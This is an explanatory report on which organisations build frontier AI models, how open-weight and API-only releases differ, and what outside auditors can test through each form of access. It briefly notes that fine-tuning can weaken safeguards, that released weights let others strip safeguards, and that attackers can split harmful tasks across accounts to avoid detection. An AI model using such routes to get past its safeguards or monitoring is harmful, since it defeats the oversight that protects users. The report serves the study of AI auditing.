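# Who develops frontier AI models, and what open-weight and API-only release let outsiders check

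## Frontier models, their developers and the forms of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A single model can summarise a document, write software, answer graduate-level science questions and operate a computer. Definitions differ on how close to the top a model must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) allows a lag of one year behind the best performance on a broad set of capability tests, while other definitions use the computing power spent on training. Few organisations develop leading models from scratch because of the cost, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

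These organisations give outsiders very different levels of access. The US company Anthropic sells use of its Claude models but keeps the models themselves private. The Chinese company DeepSeek puts its models online for anyone to copy. This choice determines much of what outsiders can learn about a model, and who can intervene when it causes harm.

### The parts of a model

A language model is a neural network, a program with many layers of small processing units and connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The weights store what the finished model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and any other learned values). Simon Willison (2026), a programmer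 who publishes notes on new models, put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

Running a model requires its weights and inference code, the software that loads the weights and computes an answer. The training data and training code are not needed to run the model, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rebuild it or explain why it turned out as it did. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* describes a consensus on this list of parts. A commercial product adds an interface, standing instructions that precede the user's words, filters on inputs and outputs, and logs.

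### Six forms of release

Developers have long had more choices than the "open" and "closed" that public debate tends to focus on. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and used the intervals to study possible harms. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, drew on five years of such cases to describe six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders can audit a more open system more easily, but its developer finds it harder to control the risks. Later writers have divided the range slightly differently, but six forms cover most current practice.

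Under internal use only, the developer releases nothing, and outsiders may not even know that the model exists. Brundage and colleagues point out that models a company never deploys to the public also pose risks. An app without an API, such as the image generator Midjourney, lets people type requests and receive outputs through a fixed interface, but gives them no other access to the model.

An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to the model. Users still receive only outputs, but a researcher can send the model ten thousand questions overnight, and a company can build the model into its own product. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the altered weights stay on the server.

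In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, usually with inference code but without the training data or training code. Licence terms vary. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Very large products must also display the model's name. These conditions mainly affect large businesses and hardly affect a researcher with a server. Other developers attach almost no conditions. Willison noted in July 2025 that the Chinese developers Qwen (part of Alibaba) and Z.ai were using Apache 2 and MIT, two standard permissive licences. The kind of files released is the same under all these licences, and a licence does not physically stop anyone from running them.

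A fully open release adds the training data and training code. OLMo is a common example. Sources disagree on how to classify BLOOM, which came from a research collaboration of more than a thousand people. Its weights, data and code are all available. The *International AI Safety Report* puts it one step short of fully open because its licence restricts some uses, while slides on the open-source definition from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list it as open source.

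A developer can open a closed model at any time, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can close an open-weight model again. A developer can also lose control of when a model's weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI began with hosted access to its image model Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

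### Open-weight and open-source

Most downloadable frontier models are open-weight, not open-source, though people use "open source" for both. The Beijing city government called Kimi K3 open-source in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), though Willison observed that Moonshot itself uses "open weight" for the model. Tse and colleagues explain why "open source" is the wrong label for most such models, but the profile of Z.AI in the same framework credits the company with the "first open-source trillion-parameter model".

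People confuse open weights with open source partly because anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it by fine-tuning, much as a programmer can change a program using its source code. But a programmer can also read source code to study how the program works, while weights are produced by training and contain no readable record of the data or decisions that went into it. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) gives another reason for the confusion: an AI system combines software, data and learned parameters, each of which can be open or closed separately, so a company can publish one part and call the whole system "open". James Landay, the institute's director, prefers the phrase "open distribution" for weights alone.

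Under the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition*, weights count as open source only if they come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. The Initiative asks developers to share whatever training data they legally can, while Stanford HAI would accept a thorough, auditable account of the data instead. A model could therefore be open source by these standards without being a fully open release in the strict sense.

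### Available and usable

Publishing a component of a model does not mean everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a component's availability from its accessibility, which depends on the resources needed to run it, the technical skill it requires and how useful it is once running. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Running the model locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computing) at reduced numerical precision, and twelve at full precision with the longest inputs. At early-2025 prices, the chips alone cost 200,000 to 300,000 dollars.

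Kimi K3 needs even more memory. Its weights take up twelve Nvidia H200s, a larger chip. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a deployment guide from the vLLM software project, rates the job "hard" and recommends two linked servers on that hardware. A university group without such machines may find a closed model with a cheap, well-documented API more useful than weights it can download. The group could rent the hardware, or use smaller models that imitate a large one and run on a personal computer, but testing those would not directly test the large model.

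### Developer, host and deployer

Hardware costs are one reason models often reach users through companies other than the developer. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. A host runs the model on its own servers and gives or sells access. A deployer uses the model in a product or process.

Anthropic fills all three roles when someone uses Claude in Anthropic's own chat app. With Kimi K3, different firms can fill them. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, 3 dollars per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) and 15 dollars per million of output. Moonshot can also keep selling access itself, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. A firm that builds a coding assistant on one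 of those seven services is the deployer, and it doesn't need to deal with Moonshot. Closed models can also have outside hosts, and Solaiman and colleagues list third-party APIs for both GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In that arrangement, the developer licenses the model to the host and the weights stay private.

### Four kinds of access

Researchers describe what an outsider can examine using terms borrowed from software testing. The table follows the scheme in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), but puts the model's written reasoning under grey-box access, as Brundage and colleagues do.

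| Access | What the outsider has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs, nothing more | Test questions, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus a partial view of the workings, such as output probabilities or written reasoning | Attacks guided by those probabilities, checks on how the model reached an answer |
| White-box | Full access to weights and internal activity, with the ability to train the model further | Study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities |
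| Outside-the-box | Access to what surrounds the model: training data, logs, documents, staff | Checks on data and methods, better-aimed tests |

White-box access and outside-the-box access can each exist without the other. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all its weights but may know nothing about its training data, while an auditor can read a developer's internal test reports without having access to the weights.

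Researchers use the terms "black-box" and "white-box" access differently enough to mislead readers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include the model's written reasoning in black-box access. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically excludes it. Calling an audit "white-box" therefore doesn't establish whether the auditors saw the training data.

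### Four tasks of oversight

Oversight here means finding out what a model can do, checking the developer's claims about it, noticing harm when people use it, and getting faults corrected. Evaluators need access to the model to find out what it can do, and the type of access, shown in the table above, largely determines how thorough their tests can be. Checking a claim may also require records, for instance when a developer reports that it removed certain material from the training data. Noticing harm requires seeing how people use the model, or at least a way for victims and users to report harm. A correction helps only if it reaches the copies people are running.

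The last two tasks depend less on what an evaluator can inspect than on who operates the model.

### One request, followed through both arrangements

Suppose a customer asks a garden shop's online assistant which two weedkillers she can safely mix. The shop is the deployer, and if the model is available only through an API, its developer is also the host.

Her message goes first to the shop's server. The shop can store it, refuse it or add standing instructions that she never sees. The shop's software then sends the whole text to the developer, along with a key that identifies the shop's account. The developer can limit the number of requests or block the account. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even a provider with full control of its API has a limited view of what people downstream, such as this customer, are doing.

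Next, the developer can screen the text for signs of misuse before the model processes it. While the model generates an answer, the developer can monitor the internal computations and the written reasoning, which the shop may never receive. Another filter can then alter or withhold the output. The shop receives the result, can check it again, and displays it.

An outside researcher sees none of this exchange. She can buy her own access and ask the same question, but if the system refuses, she cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. Casper and colleagues list this inability to study components separately as one of the main limits of black-box testing. If the advice was dangerous and someone reports it, the developer can fix the fault for every customer at once. The developer can also change the model without notice, and then the researcher's results describe a system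 that no longer exists.

Now suppose the shop has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. The download site could have required an account, and it can remove the files later, but existing copies remain. The customer's message goes only to the shop's server, so the developer doesn't see it. The only filters are those the shop has installed. The shop can record or alter any part of the computation, and it decides whether to keep logs. It may also have weakened the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless customer-service data, an effect that Tse and colleagues report even for commonly used datasets.

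If the weights are open, the researcher can download them, repeat the question and examine what happens inside the network. With no filter, a refusal must come from the model itself. But she is testing the published model. The shop's version has its own instructions, fine-tuning and filters, and she can't inspect it any more than she could inspect the model behind the API. If she finds a fault, the developer can publish corrected weights, but the shop doesn't have to use them.

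A garden shop is unlikely to own the two servers full of data-centre GPUs needed to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so it would probably buy access from a host. The request then travels much as it did in the API-only case, except that the host does the screening, logging and blocking, to whatever standard it chooses. Moonshot doesn't see the exchange unless it is the host. Moonshot's fixes to K3 reach the customer only once the shop's host installs them.

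## Which organisations build frontier models, by sector, country and form of release

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, but the exact list of developers depends on how researchers choose the models. They mainly use one of three criteria: whether a model appears on a curated list of notable models, how much computing power went into training it, or how close it comes to the best current performance. The rules they then use to assign each model to an organisation, sector, country and form of release also affect the result.

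### A curated list of notable models

Most published counts rely on a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. In June 2026 it held 3,545 models. Epoch marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above one million US dollars in 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
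- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
- comparable historical significance

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model they consider equally notable. Epoch's published rules are slightly inconsistent, since the main page for the database sets the citation threshold at 1,000.

This definition covers far more than frontier models. Epoch's examples of state-of-the-art models include GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. A university group can get onto the list by leading a narrow field, without building anything like Claude or Kimi K3. A company that releases often will also have a high count, because the count doesn't reflect how strong each model is. Epoch limits this effect by preferring the version with the most training compute when a developer releases one model in several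 sizes.

The citation rule probably works against recent academic models. A paper from autumn 2025 had little chance of collecting 5,000 citations by the following spring, while a large company's model can pass the cost or user threshold almost immediately. A new university model mostly has to qualify by leading a benchmark or by having Epoch's staff judge it notable.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so Epoch AI treats compute as a proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

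A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, with a 90% confidence interval of 45 to 148. A threshold that moves with the largest training run gives steadier numbers, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of that run. Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model is also relative, covering models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI previously used the top five, and the wider definition includes more developers even if no company has changed what it does.

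Compute is also hard to measure, because leading companies often don't publish it. Epoch estimates it from the model's size and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. When Epoch lacks those details, it may use benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score.

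To test this method, Epoch AI left out known models one at a time and tried to predict their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which can easily move a model across a legal threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Epoch warns that estimates it labels "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. For many closed models, the compute figure is inferred from performance, so the two criteria are less independent than they look.

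### Closeness to the best performance

A performance criterion limits how far a model can trail the best one available. Brundage and colleagues set the limit at one year. Applying a limit like this requires converting test scores into time.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models of different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. Among open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before, and Amazon's Ergo had 323 and was 177 days behind.

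A single index hides large differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its rivals on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. The open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro (77.9) and Ergo (74.2) scored slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On Terminal-Bench Science, which sets scientific research tasks in a command-line environment, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9, far ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro (35.7) and Ergo (21.3). By these figures, both open-weight models are at the frontier in coding but far behind it in science. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had a product to promote, but it also published Ergo's low science score.

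All three criteria can miss models that a company keeps for internal use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

### Who enters and who drops out

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated were trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. They include Metabrain from the Saudi oil company Aramco, two models from the US start-up Inflection, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Three of the 33 are video generators, not general-purpose models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have no models on the list.

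But a compute threshold misses developers that get strong results from smaller training runs. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best US model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. DeepSeek's earlier V2 model used only a tenth of the EU's threshold. Epoch also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently exclude, so a developer's absence from the 33 is weak evidence about the size of its training runs.

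The table compares five developers on the three criteria. Its second column uses the AI Index's chart of twenty organisations with notable models in 2025.

| Developer | Notable models in 2025 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 | Within a year of the best model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 3 | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Not listed | No | Yes |
| Inflection | Not listed | Yes | No |
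| University of Illinois | 3 | No | No |

Inflection's models are from the same generation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They meet a fixed compute threshold but are far too old to pass a one-year performance test. Amazon is included because of a single release in December 2026.

The comparison between countries also depends on the criterion. Of Epoch's 33 high-compute models, 26 come from developers headquartered in the United States and four from developers headquartered in China. The curated counts for 2025, as first published, included 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. The periods differ, since the high-compute list goes back to GPT-4, but anyone who used only that list would seriously underestimate Chinese developers.

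### The AI Index counts for 2025

The AI Index takes its model counts from Epoch's curated list. The first edition of its chapter *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, academia one, industry and academia together five, and other bodies two. OpenAI had 19 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

The first edition of the report has 50 models for the United States and 30 for China, while the Stanford HAI web page for the chapter has 59 and 35, which match a revised edition. According to a footnote, the figures differ because the AI Index used two different snapshots of Epoch's database, and Epoch keeps adding models to it, including older ones.

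| | First edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date of Epoch's data | 12 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
| Notable models in 2025 | 95 | 102 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Industry | 87 | 93 |
| Academia | 1 | 2 |
| Industry-academia collaborations | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |
| Available by API | 45 | 47 |
| Released without training code | 80 | 81 |

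Part of the change comes from delays in finding models. Epoch tries to add the most prominent releases within days but says less prominent ones can take months. However, the total rose by only seven models, while the counts for the countries in the chart rose by a combined 18. Unless nearly every new entry belonged to several countries, Epoch must also have added or changed country labels on models already in the database. The AI Index doesn't explain this part of the difference.

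Both editions show 98 notable models for 2024, but the revision raises the next year's count from 95 to 102, which turns a small fall into a small rise. The revised text still says that developers released fewer notable models than the year before. A difference of a few models from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

### How the counts treat countries and universities

The AI Index credits a model to a country if at least one author of its paper works for an institution there. A model with authors in Beijing and California counts once for China and once for the United States. The country figures in the revised chart add up to 107, though the list has only 102 models.

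Other counts assign countries differently. When Epoch AI compared Chinese training runs with others, it called a model Chinese if at least one organisation behind it was headquartered in China. This rule would leave out a model that a US company's researchers built in Beijing, unless a Chinese organisation also took part. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses a much lower compute threshold, 10²³ FLOP, and assigns models by the authors' institutions. It has the same double-counting problem, and Our World in Data warns that it may have missed models kept secret.

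The academia count leaves out much of the universities' work. The first edition lists four notable models for Tsinghua University in Beijing and three for the University of Illinois, but only one for academia as a sector. At least three of Tsinghua's four must therefore be in another category, most likely collaborations with companies, so it would be misleading to credit Tsinghua with building all four alone.

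Universities once had a larger share. The revised edition credits Tsinghua and Stanford with 26 notable models each from 2014 to 2025, compared with 193 for Google and 60 for OpenAI. OpenAI released a third of its 60 in 2025.

### Forms of release in the counts

API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 models in the first edition. Open weights with no restrictions on use came second. The Stanford HAI chapter has separate categories for open weights limited to non-commercial use and open weights that allow wider use on certain conditions.

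Developers withheld training code far more often than weights. They released 80 of the 95 models without it and published it under an open-source licence for only four, so most open-weight models on the list came without their training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar result for training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases checked in August 2026 included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

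*AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 were open-weight. The OECD counted models that cloud companies offered commercially, including many that would not qualify as notable or near the frontier. Closed models are more common among the most prominent releases.

The highest-scoring models are closed. Mozilla found that the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open-weight. Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) that by mid-November, on a newer version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. All three are closed models from US companies.

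### The main developers in December 2026

The next table lists seventeen developers and their main models. Release dates for November's closed models come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on company announcements. Several developers listed with a 2025 date have newer models, and the others may too. "API-only" includes models that people can also use in the developer's own app.

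| Developer | Country | Kind of organisation | Main model | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Company | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | API-only; the separate gpt-oss family (August 2025) is open-weight |
| Anthropic | United States | Company | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026) | API-only |
| Google | United States | Company | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November 2026) | API-only |
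| Amazon | United States | Company | Ergo (1 December 2026) | Open-weight |
| Meta | United States | Company | Muse Spark Open (2026) | Open-weight; Muse Spark (April 2026) began as closed |
| Nvidia | United States | Company | Nemotron family (growing, December 2026) | Open-weight |
| xAI | United States | Company | Grok 4 (2025) | API-only |
| Moonshot AI | China | Company | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights 4 November 2026) | Open-weight |
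| Alibaba | China | Company | Qwen4-Max (16 November 2026) | API-only; other Qwen models are open-weight |
| Z.ai | China | Company | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek | China | Company | DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | Open-weight |
| MiniMax | China | Company | MiniMax-M2 (2025) | Open-weight |
| ByteDance | China | Company | Doubao-pro (on Epoch's mid-2025 list) | API-only |
| Mistral | France | Company | Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Open-weight |
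| LG AI Research | South Korea | Company laboratory | EXAONE 4.0 (2025) | Open-weight |
| Ai2 | United States | Non-profit | OLMo 3.1 (2025) | Fully open |
| Swiss public consortium | Switzerland | Publicly funded | Apertus (2025) | Fully open |

The table only partly supports the common description of US developers as closed and Chinese developers as open. The three highest-scoring US companies keep the weights of their main models private, and four of the six Chinese companies publish theirs. However, Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max only through an API, while Amazon, Meta and Nvidia publish weights. One company may use both forms of release, so a regulator who wanted to know how much outsiders can inspect would have to look at each model.

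Whether Mistral counts as a frontier developer depends heavily on the criterion. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large and Large 2 both passed 10²⁵ FLOP, so Mistral was one of the few developers outside the United States and China on the compute list. The AI Index credits France with one notable model in 2025 and doesn't name Mistral among its twenty organisations. In the DeepSWE results that Amazon published, Mistral Large 4 scored 59.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation, scored 60.1.

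South Korea came third in the curated counts of notable models, and LG AI Research developed four of its models. No South Korean developer was on Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so these two lists do not show that the country had a frontier developer in the stricter sense.

### Universities, non-profits and public projects

Organisations outside industry rarely compete for the highest overall score, mainly because training is expensive. Some publish much more about their models than companies do, which makes them important for research even when their models are weaker.

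Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a US non-profit that develops the fully open OLMo models. The AI Index says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. OLMo 3 still clearly trails commercial models on some tests. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 78.1%, while the four commercial models in the same chart scored between 91.3% and 95.7%.

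Governments can provide the hardware that a university or non-profit lacks. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released its weights, data and training code, as the BLOOM collaboration did earlier. In China, the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Lab has two notable models in the revised AI Index.

None of these projects has a model on Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers can trace how training data shaped an OLMo model, but the findings may not carry over to the larger models that most people use, whose developers keep the training data private.

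### Why some developers publish weights

A company that publishes a model's weights competes for paying users with every host that can run the model, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3. It therefore needs either some other benefit to make up for lost sales or a business that never relied mainly on those sales.

Amazon is a clear case of the second kind. Ergo's weights are free to download and use commercially, subject to an acceptable-use policy. Amazon also offers Ergo on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), Amazon announced Ergo together with a new system built around its own Trainium chips. If Ergo attracts businesses to Amazon's cloud, Amazon can earn money from hosting and hardware without charging for the weights. Nvidia, which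 publishes the Nemotron models, likewise sells the chips that other developers' models run on.

Amazon's stated reason is that its customers want control over their AI, including the ability to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Anews reported that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's artificial general intelligence unit, told CNBC that customers were looking for open-weight models from US developers because they were unsure about the security and regulation of foreign models, and about whether they would keep their access to them. Until recently, many of the strongest open-weight models came from China.

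It isn't clear whether this strategy will be profitable. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, a summary of CNBC's reporting, cites Wei Sun, chief analyst at the research firm Counterpoint. She thinks open models may steer work towards a company's cloud services and hardware but considers lasting revenue uncertain. Falling prices are one reason for doubt. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, but spending grew only 7.6-fold because the average price fell 83%. Those figures cover open and closed models together, so they don't show how much the sellers of open-weight models earned.

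Chinese developers have less AI revenue to protect. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Besides selling access to models, the Chinese firms earn money from consumer apps, projects for businesses and governments, and licensing fees, and indirectly through cloud services and advertising. Free weights can help with several of these. Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence, for instance, lets it negotiate fees with large sellers of access to the model. Open weights also attract foreign businesses that might otherwise never have tried a developer's models.

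#### Meta and OpenAI

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. In April 2026 it launched its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Later that year it released an open-weight version, Muse Spark Open, which it described as the most capable US model of its kind.

The Indian Express interprets Meta's release of Muse Spark Open as an attempt to regain ground from Chinese open-weight developers. If programmers around the world build products on a model, its developer can influence the tools and technical standards they use, even if it sells them nothing directly. Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, still scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark. Meta claimed to have the best US open-weight model, but Ergo then beat Muse Spark Open on DeepSWE by 74.2 to 56.6 in Amazon's own tests.

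Commercial motives explain this sequence better than a fixed commitment to openness does. Meta opened its models when it had a strong one, closed the next, and opened again when rivals were winning over developers. The timing doesn't prove a commercial motive, and Meta may also have weighed safety or legal risks. Past releases are a poor guide to whether researchers will get the next model's weights.

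OpenAI made a more limited change. It came to favour closed models after publishing GPT-2 in 2019, and *AI openness* calls OpenAI's release of the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 a significant shift. But OpenAI still keeps its flagship models closed. It offers the two models announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API. OpenAI can use gpt-oss to reach customers who insist on running a model themselves, while still charging for access to its strongest models. Alibaba divides its range in the same way, with open-weight Qwen models alongside the closed Qwen4-Max. Outsiders can study the weights of both companies' open models, but not those of their flagships.

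#### What closed developers keep

A company that mainly sells access has to recover the cost of training and running its models from its customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion US dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic charges 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If the weights were public, another company could host the same model and charge much less, because it would not have paid to develop it.

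Closed release also lets a developer change the terms of access. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at 2 dollars for input and 10 dollars for output, and announced that both prices would double at the end of November. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027 but may retire it after that. Moonshot cannot reprice or withdraw copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

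Safety is another reason to keep weights private. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic sells two versions of its latest model. Fable 5.2 is available to the public. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so a security company can use it to look for software flaws. Anthropic offers Mythos through verification programmes for organisations in those fields and through a security product for business customers. It can enforce the difference between the versions only because the model stays on servers it controls or licenses. If Anthropic released Fable's weights, an organisation that had failed the checks could try to remove the safeguards itself.

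## What outsiders can test through an API

Anyone who can open an account can test an API-only model by sending it requests and scoring the replies. This is black-box access, which Casper and colleagues consider insufficient for a rigorous audit. Careful black-box testing can still reveal a lot about how a service behaves, but less about the underlying model.

### A test, step by step

Suppose the researcher from the weedkiller example wants to know how often a service gives dangerous advice about mixing household chemicals. She plans to ask it 3,000 questions.

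An outside tester first opens an account and accepts the terms of use, which may limit what she can test. Her account can also affect which version of the service she reaches. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a host can serve different configurations under one model name to different users, regions or account tiers, for example while it tests an update on part of its traffic.

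Next she writes her questions, chooses a model name and picks settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model's tokens are chosen. Some model names refer to a snapshot, which is a single dated version. Others are aliases, which the developer can point to a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek has offered since May 2024 and has pointed to several versions. If the researcher records only an alias, other people may be unable to tell which version she tested.

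An outside tester's questions pass through the same host filters and model as a business customer's requests, and the host may add its own instructions. The tester receives the final text and sometimes a little more, such as the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Developers of closed models rarely share the model's full written reasoning.

Finally, she scores the answers, often with the help of a program or a second model because reading 3,000 of them takes so long. Scores can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a check in which 11 models received the same prompt twice, once with a tight limit on output length and once with a generous one. Eight failed under the tight limit but gave valid output under the generous one. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and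 the reasoning can use up the whole limit. If those replies are marked wrong, the test's output limit lowers the model's score.

### What a result describes

The researcher's results always describe the service as she reached it. Only some of them also say much about the model.

| Observation | About the service | About the model |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous answer | The safeguards let it through | The model can produce it |
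| A refusal | The service declined the request | Little, because a filter may have refused |
| A wrong answer | Users with the same settings may get it too | It failed here but might succeed with other prompts or settings |
| A higher refusal rate than last month | Something has probably changed | Little, because the filters or instructions may have changed |

A dangerous answer is more informative than a refusal. Even if the service refuses all 3,000 questions, the model may still be able to identify exactly which chemicals produce a toxic gas. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on the commercial version can hide the upper limit of a model's capabilities. A dangerous answer also needs some caution if the service divides requests among several models, because testers may not know which one produced it. None of the nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses in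 its responses how it routed a request.

For many purposes, though, the service is the right thing to test. The garden shop's customers use the model together with its filters and hidden instructions, so a test through the API covers the combination that can harm them. It can also reveal faults that a test of the model alone would miss, such as a filter that blocks someone asking what to do after breathing in fumes.

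An ordinary account is better than special access for some tests. Brundage and colleagues discuss attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several accounts. Testers can find out whether a company notices this only if it treats them like any other customer.

The API can still differ from the developer's own products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed complaints about its coding tool to three product changes in March and April 2026, each of which affected a different part of the traffic. The API and the model's weights were unaffected, so a researcher testing the API would not have found the problems that the tool's users had.

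### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the researcher gets no dangerous answers at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper bound. If each query has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

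(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if customers asked the service a million such questions a day, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers.

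She would need three million clean queries to bring the bound down to one in a million. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, a query with 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 2 cents. Her 3,000 questions would cost about 65 dollars, and three million would cost about 65,000 dollars.

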